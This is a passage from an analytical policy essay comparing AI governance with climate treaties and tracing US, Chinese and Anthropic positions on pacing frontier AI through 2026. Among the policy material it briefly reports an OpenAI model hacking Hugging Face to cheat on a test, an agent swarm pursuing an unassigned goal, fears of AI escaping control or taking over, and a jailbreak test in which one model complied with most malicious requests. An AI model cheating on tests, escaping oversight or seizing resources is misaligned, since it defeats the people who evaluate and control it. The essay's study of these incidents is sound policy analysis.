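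Payments are also less risky when there is no race. The United States could help pay for new refrigerator factories in China without making itself less safe, but helping to pay for advanced chips there would make it less safe. Cheating also matters more in a race. A country that secretly exceeds its emissions limit for a year barely changes the climate, so the others have plenty of time to respond. In AI, they could have only a few months.

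Some AI proposals copy trade penalties, which face the same limit here as in the climate club at a carbon price of $100 a tonne. A tariff works only if it hurts a country more than restraint would. A government that expects the winner of the AI race to gain lasting military superiority would probably accept almost any tariff to stay in the race. A tariff could be enough to restrain a government that thinks second place is nearly as good as first.

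An AI agreement should be easier to reach than a climate treaty in one respect, because it needs fewer countries at the start. A climate treaty has to include every major emitter, and coalitions that large are unstable in the models. The United States and China do most frontier AI work, and a coalition of two can be stable even without penalties if free-riding is the only problem. But the two countries are also racing each other, which is a harder problem to solve.

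An AI treaty with differentiated obligations would also need to assign them differently from Kyoto. Kyoto relied on lists of rich and developing countries from 1992, and the lists stayed the same while China became the world's largest emitter. Developing countries make a similar case for lighter duties in AI. A fixed list might stay accurate for years for countries far from the frontier, but for a follower seven or eight months behind, it could be out of date before the treaty took effect. Duties that rose automatically with a country's computing power or the capability of its models would avoid this problem and be closer to the graduation rule that American negotiators had in mind before Kyoto.

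## The United States since 2025: why the leader resists international rules

In 1997, American senators named the terms on which they might accept limits on emissions. The Trump administration, by contrast, has opposed international texts on AI since January 2025, even non-binding ones. It has also worked hard to limit what China can buy. This record fits the common claim that leaders resist international rules, but being ahead can't be the whole explanation. The United States was also ahead in 2023 and 2024, when the Biden administration signed one international text on AI and sponsored another.

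### From Paris to the UN panel

Vice President JD Vance set out the new policy at the Paris AI Action Summit on 11 February 2025. He said he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. He warned that excessive regulation "could kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off", and said his government planned to keep the American lead (Roll Call, *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris*, 2025). He still supported international rules that would foster the technology instead of strangling it. He complained specifically about European laws on online content and privacy, which impose costs on American companies.

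About 60 countries signed the summit's statement, including China and India, according to the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*. The United States and Britain refused for largely different reasons. CSIS's *France’s AI Action Summit* reports that the United States disliked the emphasis on multilateralism and the references to inclusivity and diversity. Britain complained that the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and avoided harder questions about national security. In Silicon UK's *US, UK Refuse To Sign AI Declaration*, a British government source denied that Britain was trying to win favour with Washington. If Britain's stated reasons were sincere, it wanted a more demanding text, and GIGA oversimplifies by treating the two refusals as a single shift. China's signature is also weak evidence of what it wants from international rules, because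 the statement was not binding.

In July 2025 the White House published its main AI strategy, *America's AI Action Plan*, which describes AI as a race for "global dominance". It predicts that the country with the biggest AI ecosystem will set the world's technical standards and gain both economically and militarily (quoted in Asia Times). The plan also complains that too many efforts by bodies such as the United Nations, the OECD and the G7 have promoted burdensome regulation or vague codes of conduct, or have come under the influence of Chinese companies (full text in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan*, 2025). It proposes using American influence inside those bodies rather than leaving them.

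Michael Kratsios, the White House technology adviser, told the UN Security Council that September, "We totally reject all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control," according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (2025). He argued that overregulation encourages centralisation and makes tyranny more likely, and he listed "so-called existential risk" among the "ideological fixations" that endanger progress. He rejected global governance of AI again in New Delhi in February 2026, according to AFP's *U.S. ‘totally’ rejects global AI governance* (2026).

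The same month, the United States forced a vote in the UN General Assembly on appointing 40 experts to a new scientific panel on AI. It lost by 117 votes to two, with only Paraguay joining it. America's allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, as did China and Russia, according to Newsday. The panel's main task is to write an annual summary of existing research on AI, and it has no power to regulate. According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel*, the American delegate nonetheless called the panel a "significant overreach" and told the UN not to "regulate or stifle" technologies that would decide economic and strategic competition.

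By June 2026 the administration was offering an alternative to international rules. IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026) reports that Jacob Helberg, a senior State Department official, unveiled a Declaration on AI Opportunity at a summit in Washington and urged partnerships among free-market economies. The American position on global controls was much the same in late September, according to The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026).

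### Will a lead gained by speed last?

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, the legal scholar Gilad Abiri (2025) identifies three things a government must believe for this policy to make sense: a lead gained by speed will last, rules slow development significantly, and being first makes the country safer on balance. Abiri rejects all three, so this is a critic's version of the argument, but American officials have publicly said something close to each.

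The best evidence for a lasting lead concerns money and chips. Frontier models need data centres that cost billions of dollars, and American companies attracted $109 billion of private AI investment in 2024, compared with $9.3 billion in China. A lead in computing power may also reinforce itself, because a company with more chips can run more experiments, find better algorithms and use its own models for AI research.

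Abiri's main evidence against this is how quickly Chinese developers caught up. On Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare models' answers, the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one shrank from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025. During 2024, the gap fell from 17.5 percentage points to 0.3 on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, and from 24.3 to 1.6 on a mathematics test. Falling costs helped followers, since matching the performance of OpenAI's GPT-3 cost about $4.6 million in 2020 and $450,000 two years later.

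These percentages probably overstate the catch-up, because a test can't show much of a gap between the best models once they get nearly every question right. Measured in time, the American lead stayed at roughly seven or eight months through President Biden's executive order on AI and President Trump's repeal of it. There is no sign that deregulation has lengthened it.

How much a delay shrinks the American lead depends on how followers catch up. Suppose a safety rule delays an American model by three months. If Chinese developers mostly learn from American models, their next model will be late too, and the gap will hardly change. If they are limited mainly by their own chip supply, they will keep working during the delay and gain up to three months. Both things happen, so the lead will probably shrink by somewhere between zero and three months. A government that wants a longer lead may therefore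 do better by restricting rivals' access to chips and their copying of its models than by cutting safety rules.

### How much speed do rules cost?

OpenAI told the White House in March 2025 that American states' AI laws could hinder competitiveness and undermine national security. Supporters of the Action Plan also argue that regulation could hinder competitiveness. The R Street Institute's *Trump AI Action Plan Charts Pro-Innovation Path Forward to Beat China* interprets the administration's view as being that freedom to innovate and invest is the key to winning.

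The most striking evidence for this premise comes from China. It has had binding rules on generative AI since 2023, including a security assessment before public release, although Americans often assume that Chinese companies face no rules. After DeepSeek's success in January 2025, David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, wrote that Biden's order had "hamstrung" American companies without asking whether China would do the same. Abiri, while making a different argument, cites a report that China's security assessment held back Baidu's chatbot, ERNIE Bot, by roughly six months. This shows that a rule can delay a company by almost as long as the whole American lead.

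The delay did not last. Abiri notes that most leading Chinese models cleared the process within weeks once companies knew what paperwork to submit, and that 346 services had registered by March 2025. Regulators in other industries have also become faster. The US Food and Drug Administration's median review time for a new drug fell from 26.6 months before 1993 to about 9.9 months in the decade to 2022. A British scheme that lets financial companies test products under supervision cut the average time to authorisation by 40%.

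Drug and finance companies are poor comparisons for companies in an AI race. A drug company can plan around a predictable ten-month review, but an AI company with a seven-month lead would lose it during such a review if its rival kept working. Abiri makes a good case that regulators can design rules that cause less delay, but a much weaker case that the delay would be too short to matter.

The argument that rules slow American companies applies more to domestic rules than to international ones, which would slow China too. To use it against a treaty, the United States has to add that China would cheat or that the treaty would burden American companies more. American officials do argue that authoritarian competitors would ignore a global pause. That is a concern about verification, which better inspections might address.

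### Does being first make a country safer?

Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, gives an example of the benefits of being first. In April 2026 it gave selected partners access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that can find software vulnerabilities and combine them into attacks without human help. Using it, Firefox's developers fixed more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. *2028*, a policy paper Anthropic published in May 2026, argues that if a Chinese developer had built such a model first, the Chinese government could have used it to break into critical American infrastructure.

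This is good evidence that a few months can matter, but the defenders benefited because Anthropic held the model back from general release. An equally fast company that released its model to everyone would have helped attackers at the same time. Being first allowed Anthropic to be careful, but American policy did not require it to be.

Abiri objects that a country that removes its safeguards to get a capability first will lose its advantage if a rival catches up within months, but will still have weaker defences. In the Action Plan, the White House lends this some support by acknowledging that engineers often can't explain why a model produced a particular output, which makes advanced AI hard to use where lives are at stake. At the Security Council meeting where Kratsios spoke, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio said scientists still did not know how to design AI that would reliably follow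 instructions and not harm people. If Bengio is right, the United States could still be harmed by its own models, even if its lead protects it from Chinese ones.

Whether the third premise holds therefore depends on which danger a government considers the main one. Being first helps against a hostile state with a better weapon, but it helps against losing control of the technology only if the leader uses its lead to slow down.

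### Anthropic's case for a wider lead

Anthropic estimates that the United States leads in AI by "at least several months" and wants it to extend that lead to 12 to 24 months by 2028. Unlike the administration, Anthropic bases its argument on safety as well as power. It argues that in a close race, companies would release models without proper testing, and governments would hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind. It also thinks the United States would have more influence over AI safety in China if it were far ahead.

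Anthropic says China has been able to keep up because of gaps in American policy. Smugglers bring chips into China, and in one case prosecutors charged three people with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers. Chinese companies also rent banned chips in data centres abroad and train their models on answers from American models. Anthropic cites an estimate that tighter restrictions would leave the United States with about 11 times as much computing power as China's AI sector.

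The company has a commercial interest in weaker Chinese competitors, so its argument needs independent support. The race model by Armstrong and colleagues provides some, because in it the leader can take more precautions as its lead grows. Evidence about Chinese developers' safety practices also supports the argument. Only three of 13 leading Chinese developers had published any safety test results by 2025. When CAISI tested models using a common trick for getting around safeguards, DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

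Models of bargaining are much less encouraging. In Stafford and Trager's model, a leader that gets too far ahead stops sharing because it no longer fears a race, and in Aarne and Petrie's calculation, a leader more confident of winning demands better terms. A two-year lead would probably give American companies more time for safety while making their government less willing to offer China anything. Anthropic expects more cooperation from China if China is far behind. That could happen if Beijing gave up hope of catching up, but the Soviet Union was also far behind in 1946 and built its own bomb instead of cooperating.

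Anthropic also expects a continuing contest for advantage rather than a race with a finish line. That is realistic, but it makes it harder to justify putting off rules until the lead is secure, because a government can always find a reason to wait if the contest never ends.

### Export controls: strict rules for a rival

The United States has used export controls to stop Chinese companies from buying the most advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. These controls are one of the few parts of AI policy that both parties support, and Anthropic credits the last three administrations with building them up. In January 2026 the House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 to extend the controls to chips that Chinese companies use remotely in other countries, but the bill had not passed the Senate by May.

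In the Action Plan, the White House sought to make other countries enforce these limits too. It wanted allies to adopt American controls and not sell China what American companies could not. It proposed punishing any that refused, using tariffs and the Foreign Direct Product Rule, which lets Washington control goods made abroad with American technology. It also wanted to explore using location checks in chips to show whether the chips had ended up in a banned country.

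This is an international system with binding rules, monitoring and penalties, much like the one that nuclear exporters built in the 1970s. The administration objects to "bureaucratic management" of AI, but evidently not to American rules that constrain China. The location checks could also help to verify a treaty that limited both countries.

Commercial interests don't explain the export controls well. New restrictions in 2025 were expected to cost Nvidia, the leading American chip designer, $8 billion in sales in a single quarter, and a government that only did what its technology companies wanted would be unlikely to have imposed them. The controls are the clearest sign that the US government wants to protect the country's AI lead for reasons beyond its companies' interests.

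### What changed between two administrations

The Biden administration signed the Bletchley Declaration on AI safety in November 2023. In March 2024 it sponsored the General Assembly's first resolution on AI. Sierra Leone's foreign minister later recalled that 120 countries had co-sponsored it and all 193 members had joined the consensus. Less than two years after the resolution passed, the United States voted almost alone against a panel of scientists.

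| | Biden, 2023–24 | Trump, 2025–26 |
|---|---|---|
| Non-binding texts and bodies | Signed the Bletchley Declaration, sponsored the UN resolution | Refused the Paris statement, opposed the UN panel |
| Domestic rules | Issued an executive order on AI safety | Repealed it |
| Binding international limits on American frontier AI | Accepted none | Accepted none |
| Chip controls on China | Tightened them | Sought tighter enforcement |

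America's rank in AI could explain the two lower rows of the table, where little changed, but it can't easily explain the upper two. The difference between the administrations is smaller than their speeches suggest, because Biden's diplomats gave up almost nothing. Abiri points out that the only firm commitment in the Bletchley Declaration was to meet again. Biden said in his farewell address that America, not China, must lead the world in AI.

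Fear of China probably didn't start the US policy, though it may have hardened it later. Trump repealed Biden's order within days of taking office, and Sacks's post citing DeepSeek as proof that the repeal had been right came afterwards. This timing doesn't fit very well with a possible defense of the common claim, which is that the United States could have had more reason to protect its lead because the lead had narrowed by 2025.

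### Party politics, industry and distrust of the UN

Party politics is the explanation that best fits the timing. Kratsios grouped existential risk with social equity and "climate catastrophism", and the Action Plan directed a federal standards agency to remove references to diversity, misinformation and climate change from its guidance on AI risk. The reported American objections in Paris concerned similar language. Republicans and Democrats disagree about these subjects, and the same disagreements accompanied the country's exits from climate agreements. But Democrats in Congress also talk about beating China, so a change of the party in power might lead the United States to sign declarations again without making binding limits much more likely.

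The influence of industry lobbying is harder to assess. Google told the White House in March 2025 that policymakers had paid "disproportionate attention to the risks", and asked for federal law to override state laws on frontier models. The Action Plan, published four months later, has a similar tone. But Trump had repealed Biden's order and Vance had spoken in Paris before those submissions arrived, and the companies' requests were mainly about domestic law. The companies also did not get everything they wanted, since the ten-year ban on state AI regulation that the House passed in May 2025 never became law. Lobbying is also partly a consequence of leading in AI, because the leading country has the most companies with a lead to defend.

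Distrust of international bodies is the best explanation for the vote on the UN panel. A group of scientists summarising published research could not have slowed any American company, so the panel threatened the American lead only if it was a first step towards regulation. The United States has also opposed the UN on matters unrelated to technology. On the day in August 2025 when the General Assembly created the panel, the United States cast the only vote against a text on cooperation between the UN and a group of former Soviet states, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*. Tech Policy Press' *The US Aims to Win the AI Race* calls the administration's attitude to international bodies often inconsistent and possibly hostile.

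The administration also doubts some of the dangers that international rules would address. Where it accepts a danger, it has been willing to regulate. The Action Plan proposed requiring every institution with federal research funding to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen orders and customers, so that nobody can use AI to help make a pathogen. The administration wanted to enforce this requirement rather than rely on voluntary promises, and to work with allies on international adoption. But the rule would place almost no burden on AI developers, so we can't infer from it whether the United States would accept a limit on frontier AI if it came to fear the technology itself.

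## China and the 2026 proposal to slow frontier AI

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed that American AI companies slow down and that Washington then seek similar limits with Beijing. American politicians responded roughly as the common claim predicts for a leader. A Chinese official criticised Amodei, and state media described the proposal as an attack on China. China's response is harder to explain, because a follower should benefit when the leader slows down.

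### Strict rules at home, development abroad

By the time of the 2026 proposal, China had been regulating AI services in detail for years. It has kept a register of algorithms since 2022 and has separate rules for recommendation algorithms, deepfakes and generative AI. In The News International's *Does China agrees with US AI safety fears?* (2026), Leia Wang of the Carnegie Endowment says that China's approach develops step by step and that regulators turned in 2026 from the content AI produces to the actions it takes. China has no general AI law yet, but *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down* (Kanchwala, 2026) notes that Beijing confirmed in May that it was speeding up work on one.

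These rules apply mainly to services that reach the public. The 2023 measures on generative AI exempt developers that don't offer their models to people in mainland China. A company can therefore train the largest model its chips allow and face a security assessment only when it wants to release the model. The government decides how demanding that assessment is.

Unlike China's own chatbot rules, a cap on frontier development would limit how capable Chinese models could become even inside the laboratory, and Beijing could not relax it without breaking an agreement. If Americans had designed the cap, they might also have set it at a level that suited them. Beijing can therefore control its own chatbots strictly and refuse a foreign cap without contradicting itself, because both choices let it decide what limits apply to Chinese AI.

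The Chinese government also promotes AI heavily. Its latest Five-Year Plan makes the use of AI one of the country's main development strategies, and local governments offer AI businesses funding and cheaper rent. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026), which draws on conversations around the World AI Conference in Shanghai, found that Chinese developers generally treat safety as something the state requires rather than as a research priority of their own.

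China's programme for other countries is also mostly about development. In the Global AI Governance Initiative, which Xi Jinping announced in October 2023, China said that AI should always remain under human control and opposed using technological monopolies and coercive measures to hold other countries back. China's premier proposed a World AI Cooperation Organisation in July 2025, and a year later Euronews' *As the West mulls slowing AI down, will China follow suit?* (2026) described China as building a rival governance body.

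At two meetings in July 2026, Chinese officials argued for sharing the benefits of AI among countries. At the first session of the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva, the Chinese envoy Jia Guide said that China was helping countries do this, according to Chen (2026) in *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance*. In a speech in Shanghai, Xi Jinping called for AI to promote shared prosperity in all countries, as Li (2026) reports in *Hong Kong can serve as a 'launch pad' for AI firms*. Xi also repeated China's commitment to open-source AI. Kendra Schaefer of the research firm Trivium China, writing in DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, found this notable because many people had speculated that the cost of training would soon force Chinese companies to stop giving their models away.

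None of these proposals would have required a Chinese developer to slow down. They resemble the Non-Proliferation Treaty's promise to share peaceful technology, but include no equivalent of its limits on nuclear weapons.

### What Amodei proposed

In June, Anthropic asked the world's major AI laboratories to slow down or temporarily pause, according to Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026). In July, an OpenAI model hacked into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models, to cheat on a test. More than 1,100 employees of AI companies then signed a petition asking the US government to help pace the industry.

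Amodei (2026) published his own proposal, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, on 12 September. He gave two reasons for slowing down. One was *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems build the next generation of AI. He thought this had been speeding up progress across the industry since about the summer. The other was the attack on Hugging Face, in which a swarm of agents had pursued a goal nobody had given it. He feared that within six to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the entire internet.

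He thought a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling stronger ones. Researchers can learn from current models both how to build AI well and what can go wrong. If a slowdown gave companies even a year or two more, and they used the time for safety research, he thought they could greatly reduce the risk.

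The plan had three steps, which governments and companies could take in any order:

- Each frontier company gives outside evaluators continuing access like an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with legal help from their governments.
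- Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Amodei said the United States should stay ahead throughout. According to The News International, he wanted to keep "democracies' AI lead over autocracies as large as possible". Stan (2026) reports in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* that he also asked Washington to stop selling China powerful chips and the equipment to make them, and to crack down on smuggling and on Chinese use of data centres abroad. The proposal therefore combined a possible limit on both countries with tighter limits on China alone.

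Two of his main competitors supported him. Elon Musk, the head of xAI, replied "Dario is right" within hours, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would take similar steps.

### Washington's answer

Asked the next day whether the industry should slow down or face tighter regulation, President Trump said that the United States was leading China in AI and that he wanted to keep it that way. He favoured "guardrails" but said that "very negative forces" were describing scenarios that would not happen. By 21 September he had called fears of human extinction from AI a "hoax".

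House Speaker Mike Johnson said on the same Sunday that Congress would not take the lead in regulating AI safety. Two days later he said that a moratorium would make the country lose its edge over China, and that AI companies could regulate themselves. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted to hold companies accountable for what they built but also thought it important to stay ahead. Qi (2026) collects these last remarks in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*.

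This is unusually direct evidence for the part of the common claim about leaders, because all three men mentioned the lead over China. It is weaker evidence that the lead decided the matter. If Trump really believed that the feared scenarios would not happen, he would have had no reason to slow down even if China had been ten years behind.

Johnson's objection also applies mainly to a slowdown by the United States alone, whereas Amodei's third step was to seek China's agreement. Amodei told CBS News that the "toughest dilemma" was what to do if China and other adversaries refused to slow down.

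*America First*, a Substack essay, questions whether the United States needs China's agreement, arguing that only one country can produce a frontier model and that coordination matters only if China would otherwise overtake the United States. Amodei's request for a crackdown on distillation assumes that Chinese companies learn much from American models. If they do, an American slowdown would slow them too, which weakens the case that slowing down alone would be ruinous.

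### Beijing's answer

On 14 September Guo Jiakun, a spokesperson for China's Foreign Ministry, warned against "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" and called for the open and inclusive development of AI for everyone. Associated Press' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026) presents this as an answer to Amodei's call for the United States to curb Chinese AI. In the published remarks, Guo neither accepted nor rejected a slowdown that would apply to both countries.

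The state-backed newspaper Global Times went much further, calling the essay a "Cold War playbook" aimed at China, according to The Straits Times' *China’s Global Times blasts Anthropic’s calls to slow AI* (2026). Later accounts sometimes merge the newspaper's response with the Foreign Ministry's. Faisal (2026), in *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research*, writes that the ministry dismissed the proposals as designed to preserve American supremacy. Guo's quoted words don't include that charge, which came from the newspaper and analysts it interviewed.

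Those analysts made three different arguments. Xin Qiang of Fudan University said that AI governance should not become a way to lock in existing advantages or constrain other countries' development. Liu Dian, also at Fudan, argued that tests and audits would slow smaller companies more than the leaders, which can absorb the cost. Ma Jihua, an industry analyst, doubted that anyone would slow down, saying, "They all want others to slow down while they keep running."

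Anthropic's own writing supports Xin's argument well. Its *2028 AI leadership* had argued that the United States could "lock in a 12-24 month lead", and Amodei also said that pacing would not sacrifice the American lead. Liu's argument is the same as the one about expensive licensing. It is plausible, though the Chinese government could pay its companies' compliance costs.

Ma's prediction looked reasonable in September. Global Times' *How US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown actually pose real* (2026) pointed to Anthropic's enormous purchases of computing power and its plans, which had become public the day before, to raise $100 billion by selling shares. It also cited The Wall Street Journal, which had observed that Anthropic had not slowed its own work. Global Times concluded that Anthropic wanted to keep its market dominance.

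The timing gives Anthropic a possible motive, but the company could profit from a rule and still be right about the danger. In November, Anthropic announced that it had delayed training its next frontier model by at least six weeks, which somewhat weakens Ma's argument.

Analysts outside the country thought China was rejecting the proposal's terms more than the concern behind them. Lian Jye Su, of the research group Omdia, said that China was "definitely not receptive" to a pause shaped by American companies, and described AI as a "core sovereignty capability". But that same month the Chinese government published the third edition of its AI safety governance framework, which covers autonomous agents, the cyber risks of frontier models and recursive self-improvement. The researcher Gabriel Wagner saw "more common ground than people might assume" between the Chinese government and Amodei.

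### The September agreement and the missing November round

Less than two weeks after that exchange, Xi visited Washington. In *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), the Center for American Progress, a think tank, had urged the two governments to discuss slowing down. They took the more modest step of setting up a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of advanced AI and a channel for communicating about incidents. They also agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term.

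Both governments announced the agreement on 26 September. *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (Wu, 2026) describes the Chinese statement as a single page with few details. The American statement did not define an incident. In talks before the summit, Bessent's side had proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threatened national security, according to *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026). It is not clear whether an attack like the one on Hugging Face would qualify. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) adds that nobody had explained what the two countries would tell each other.

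A channel of this kind puts neither side at a disadvantage in the race, because it doesn't limit training or require inspections, and each government can decide what to report. This probably explains why two governments that had just spent a fortnight rejecting or criticising a slowdown could agree to the channel so quickly. Kratsios, the White House technology adviser, set a limit on such talks when he wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance".

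The channel could still be useful. If an American model escaped its developer's control and attacked a Chinese power company, Beijing might think the attack was deliberate. A quick, credible warning through the channel could prevent retaliation. That benefit doesn't depend on which country leads, but the channel would not settle whether either country should slow down.

The next round of the dialogue was due by November, when China hosted the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen, but it has produced no known result. Kanchwala, drawing on the South China Morning Post, reports no sign that Bessent discussed the subject again with Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng at the summit, and writes that the status of the dialogue and the channel was unclear. Officials may have met privately, so the lack of a known result is better evidence of slow progress than of failure.

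### The second essay and "Development is paramount"

On 30 November, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which outlined five elements for American legislation: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing in general. He praised the White House for agreeing to the incident channel. He also restated his policy on China, which is to pursue coordination on safety "while also holding the line on export controls".

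He still rejected a complete stop, partly because he thought democracies "must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". In an essay published the same day, Altman said OpenAI had also slowed its internal development, "at a real competitive cost".

The best-known Chinese response came two days later from Gao Wen, who directs the Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen and sits on China's national strategic advisory committee on AI. "Development is paramount," he said at the International AI Cooperation and Governance Forum in Hong Kong. In his next sentence, which Faisal quotes, Gao opposed restrictions that hinder development "simply because of one concern or another". International Business Times' *OpenAI And Anthropic Want To Slow AI* (2026) and Kanchwala's article both rely on a South China Morning Post account published on 3 December.

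Gao did not oppose all limits, however. He wanted regulators to concentrate on making AI trustworthy and to restrict systems that could exceed their original design limits or rewrite their own goals. He also said that cooperation would speed up progress and that conflict would hurt both countries.

Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute for AI development strategy, objected to letting powerful people with vested interests set the pace and preferred to rely on evidence and market forces. His model was civil aviation, where strict safety rules have not stopped innovation. He called for mandatory reporting of accidents and wanted Beijing and Washington to agree on which ones to report, which would fill the main gap in the September agreement.

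The comparison with aviation favours slowing down more than Gong seems to have intended. Aviation regulators can keep an airliner out of service until its maker shows it is safe, however long that takes. If AI followed the same rule and nobody knew how to show a frontier model was safe, the rule would work as a pause.

Xue Lan, a Tsinghua University dean who moderated the session, warned that developers might not know in advance when a model would exceed the limits they had set for it. Gao's proposal depends on regulators identifying a dangerous system before it acts. If Xue is right, regulators may have to restrict more systems than Gao wants.

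Gao advises the government, but he did not speak for it. The state news agency Xinhua covered the forum in *专家学者汇聚香港共商AI全球治理* (roughly, "Experts gather in Hong Kong to discuss global AI governance") (谢, 2026). The article quotes university leaders and Hong Kong's justice secretary on legal frameworks and cooperation, but leaves out the dispute over slowing down. If Beijing had wanted to present Gao's remarks as its answer to Amodei, Xinhua would have been an obvious place to do so.

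### Chinese scientists who want joint limits

Some of China's most prominent computer scientists have asked for stricter limits than Gao did. In March 2024, Turing Award winner Andrew Yao and former Baidu president Zhang Ya-Qin joined Western scientists in Beijing to propose red lines for AI, including that no system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help. In October 2025, Yao and Zhang also signed an international statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely.

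These positions go beyond Amodei's, since he rejects a complete stop. They also show that coming from a follower state does not determine an expert's views on limits. But neither man sets Chinese policy, and a scientist gives up much less by signing a statement than a government would by accepting a treaty.

According to *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*, these scientists' statements have mainly affected Chinese public opinion, whatever their purpose. The scientists are among the most authoritative voices that ordinary Chinese people with some interest in AI hear on how the technology will affect society. This domestic effect would be surprising if Beijing were encouraging the statements to persuade Americans to slow down, as a sceptic might suspect.

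The scientists have also built an organisation, the China AI Safety and Development Association. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), in *How Some of China’s Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety*, call its emergence a pivotal moment for the country's governance of frontier AI, but expect it to face substantial challenges at home. The association's name puts safety and development together, much as Gao did in Hong Kong, and it would be a natural partner for American experts if the official dialogue stalls.

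### What a follower gains when the leader slows down

Most of Amodei's plan would slow only American companies and their allies, at least at first. The simplest explanation of China's behaviour is that a country that is behind in AI refuses anything that would stop it catching up. If that is right, China should have welcomed the first two steps and objected only to the third.

As with a delay caused by safety rules, the effect on the lead depends on how Chinese developers keep up. Suppose the United States leads by seven months and American companies work at half speed for a year, and so make six months of normal progress. The lead at the end, also measured in months of normal progress, would be roughly as follows.

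| Chinese developers | American lead after a year |
|---|---|
| Keep their normal pace | 1 month |
| Slow to half speed, because they learn mostly from American models | 7 months |
| Slow to half speed, because a treaty requires it | 7 months |
| Slow to a quarter of normal speed, because of tighter chip controls | 10 months |

The numbers are only illustrative, but they show why the rest of the plan mattered so much. China gains much ground only in the first case, which Amodei had tried to rule out. According to Chen, who cites Reuters, Amodei said democracies should slow down only as far as they could while keeping their lead. With tighter chip controls, China could even end up further behind after an American slowdown than before it.

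An American slowdown might still make China safer, because a disaster caused by an American model could harm Chinese people too. A government that feared such a disaster enough would welcome the slowdown even if the gap stayed the same. Chinese officials didn't welcome it, so they may see the danger as smaller or further off than Amodei does. They may also have seen no reason to praise a slowdown that Trump had rejected the day before.

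The economics of the race give China another reason for caution. In January 2026, executives from Alibaba, Tencent and Zhipu (also known as Z.AI) said publicly that China had only a slim chance of catching up, according to Semafor's *Chinese AI leaders warn the US' lead is widening* (2026). Beijing has shown no interest in a freeze, although that outlook should make one more attractive. It may not share the executives' pessimism, which one analyst suggested was a way of lobbying for permission to buy more powerful Nvidia chips. It may also think second place is good enough if Chinese models spread widely. Global Times reports that they account for 41% of downloads on Hugging Face, a larger share than American models.

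### What China is refusing

No government has made China an offer, so China has not formally refused one. Amodei, who proposed the slowdown, runs a company, and the US government rejected a slowdown before Beijing had replied. Analysts have to infer what China would reject in a real negotiation from the objections of its officials and advisers, which are stronger on some points than on others.

They object most clearly to a freeze. A freeze would do almost exactly what Xin complained about, which is lock in advantages, and Amodei's plan is close to a freeze. In the bargaining example from the discussion of race models, the follower likewise refused a bare freeze but accepted one if the leader shared some of the benefits. Amodei's plan offered China no such share and would have taken chips away from it.

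Access to chips is also China's main practical grievance. Asia Society heard in Shanghai that export controls and the *entity list* bothered Chinese companies more than tariffs did. The list names foreign organisations that American suppliers need a licence to sell to, and removing companies from it was the goodwill gesture people in Shanghai requested most often. Several also argued that American restrictions on computing power can undermine safety. They have an obvious interest in that argument, but it means that Washington may be able to gain Chinese cooperation on safety by easing some restrictions.

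However, if Chinese companies have to lobby their own government for permission to buy American chips, officials must see a danger in depending on a rival for hardware. A treaty that used American chips to police training would increase that dependence, so China might refuse it even if it set the same limit for both countries.

Chinese attitudes to inspection are harder to judge. Amodei's evaluators would see how a company trains its models, and a Chinese company might fear that they would pass its methods to competitors or find out where it got its chips. Yet the Chinese replies dealt mainly with American motives and barely discussed inspection. Gong's call for mandatory accident reports suggests some willingness to share information, but an embedded evaluator would need much more than those reports would provide.

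The best-supported conclusion is that China accepts some limits on AI. It restricts AI services at home, its safety framework covers recursive self-improvement, and Gao would restrict systems that could rewrite their own goals. Gao's limit overlaps with Amodei's proposed speed limit on recursive self-improvement. They differ because a company could let AI build its next model without letting any model choose its own goals, but they are close enough for negotiators to work with.

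Self-interest could explain even this willingness. American companies are closest to full recursive self-improvement, so a ban would hold them back first and give Chinese companies time to catch up. China's support for a ban would not prove that it cares more about avoiding disaster than about its rank. A better test would be an offer to limit both countries at the same level and ease the chip controls in return for inspection. If Beijing refused that too, its complaint about locked-in advantages would be much less credible.

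## The European Union: a region behind in AI that regulated first

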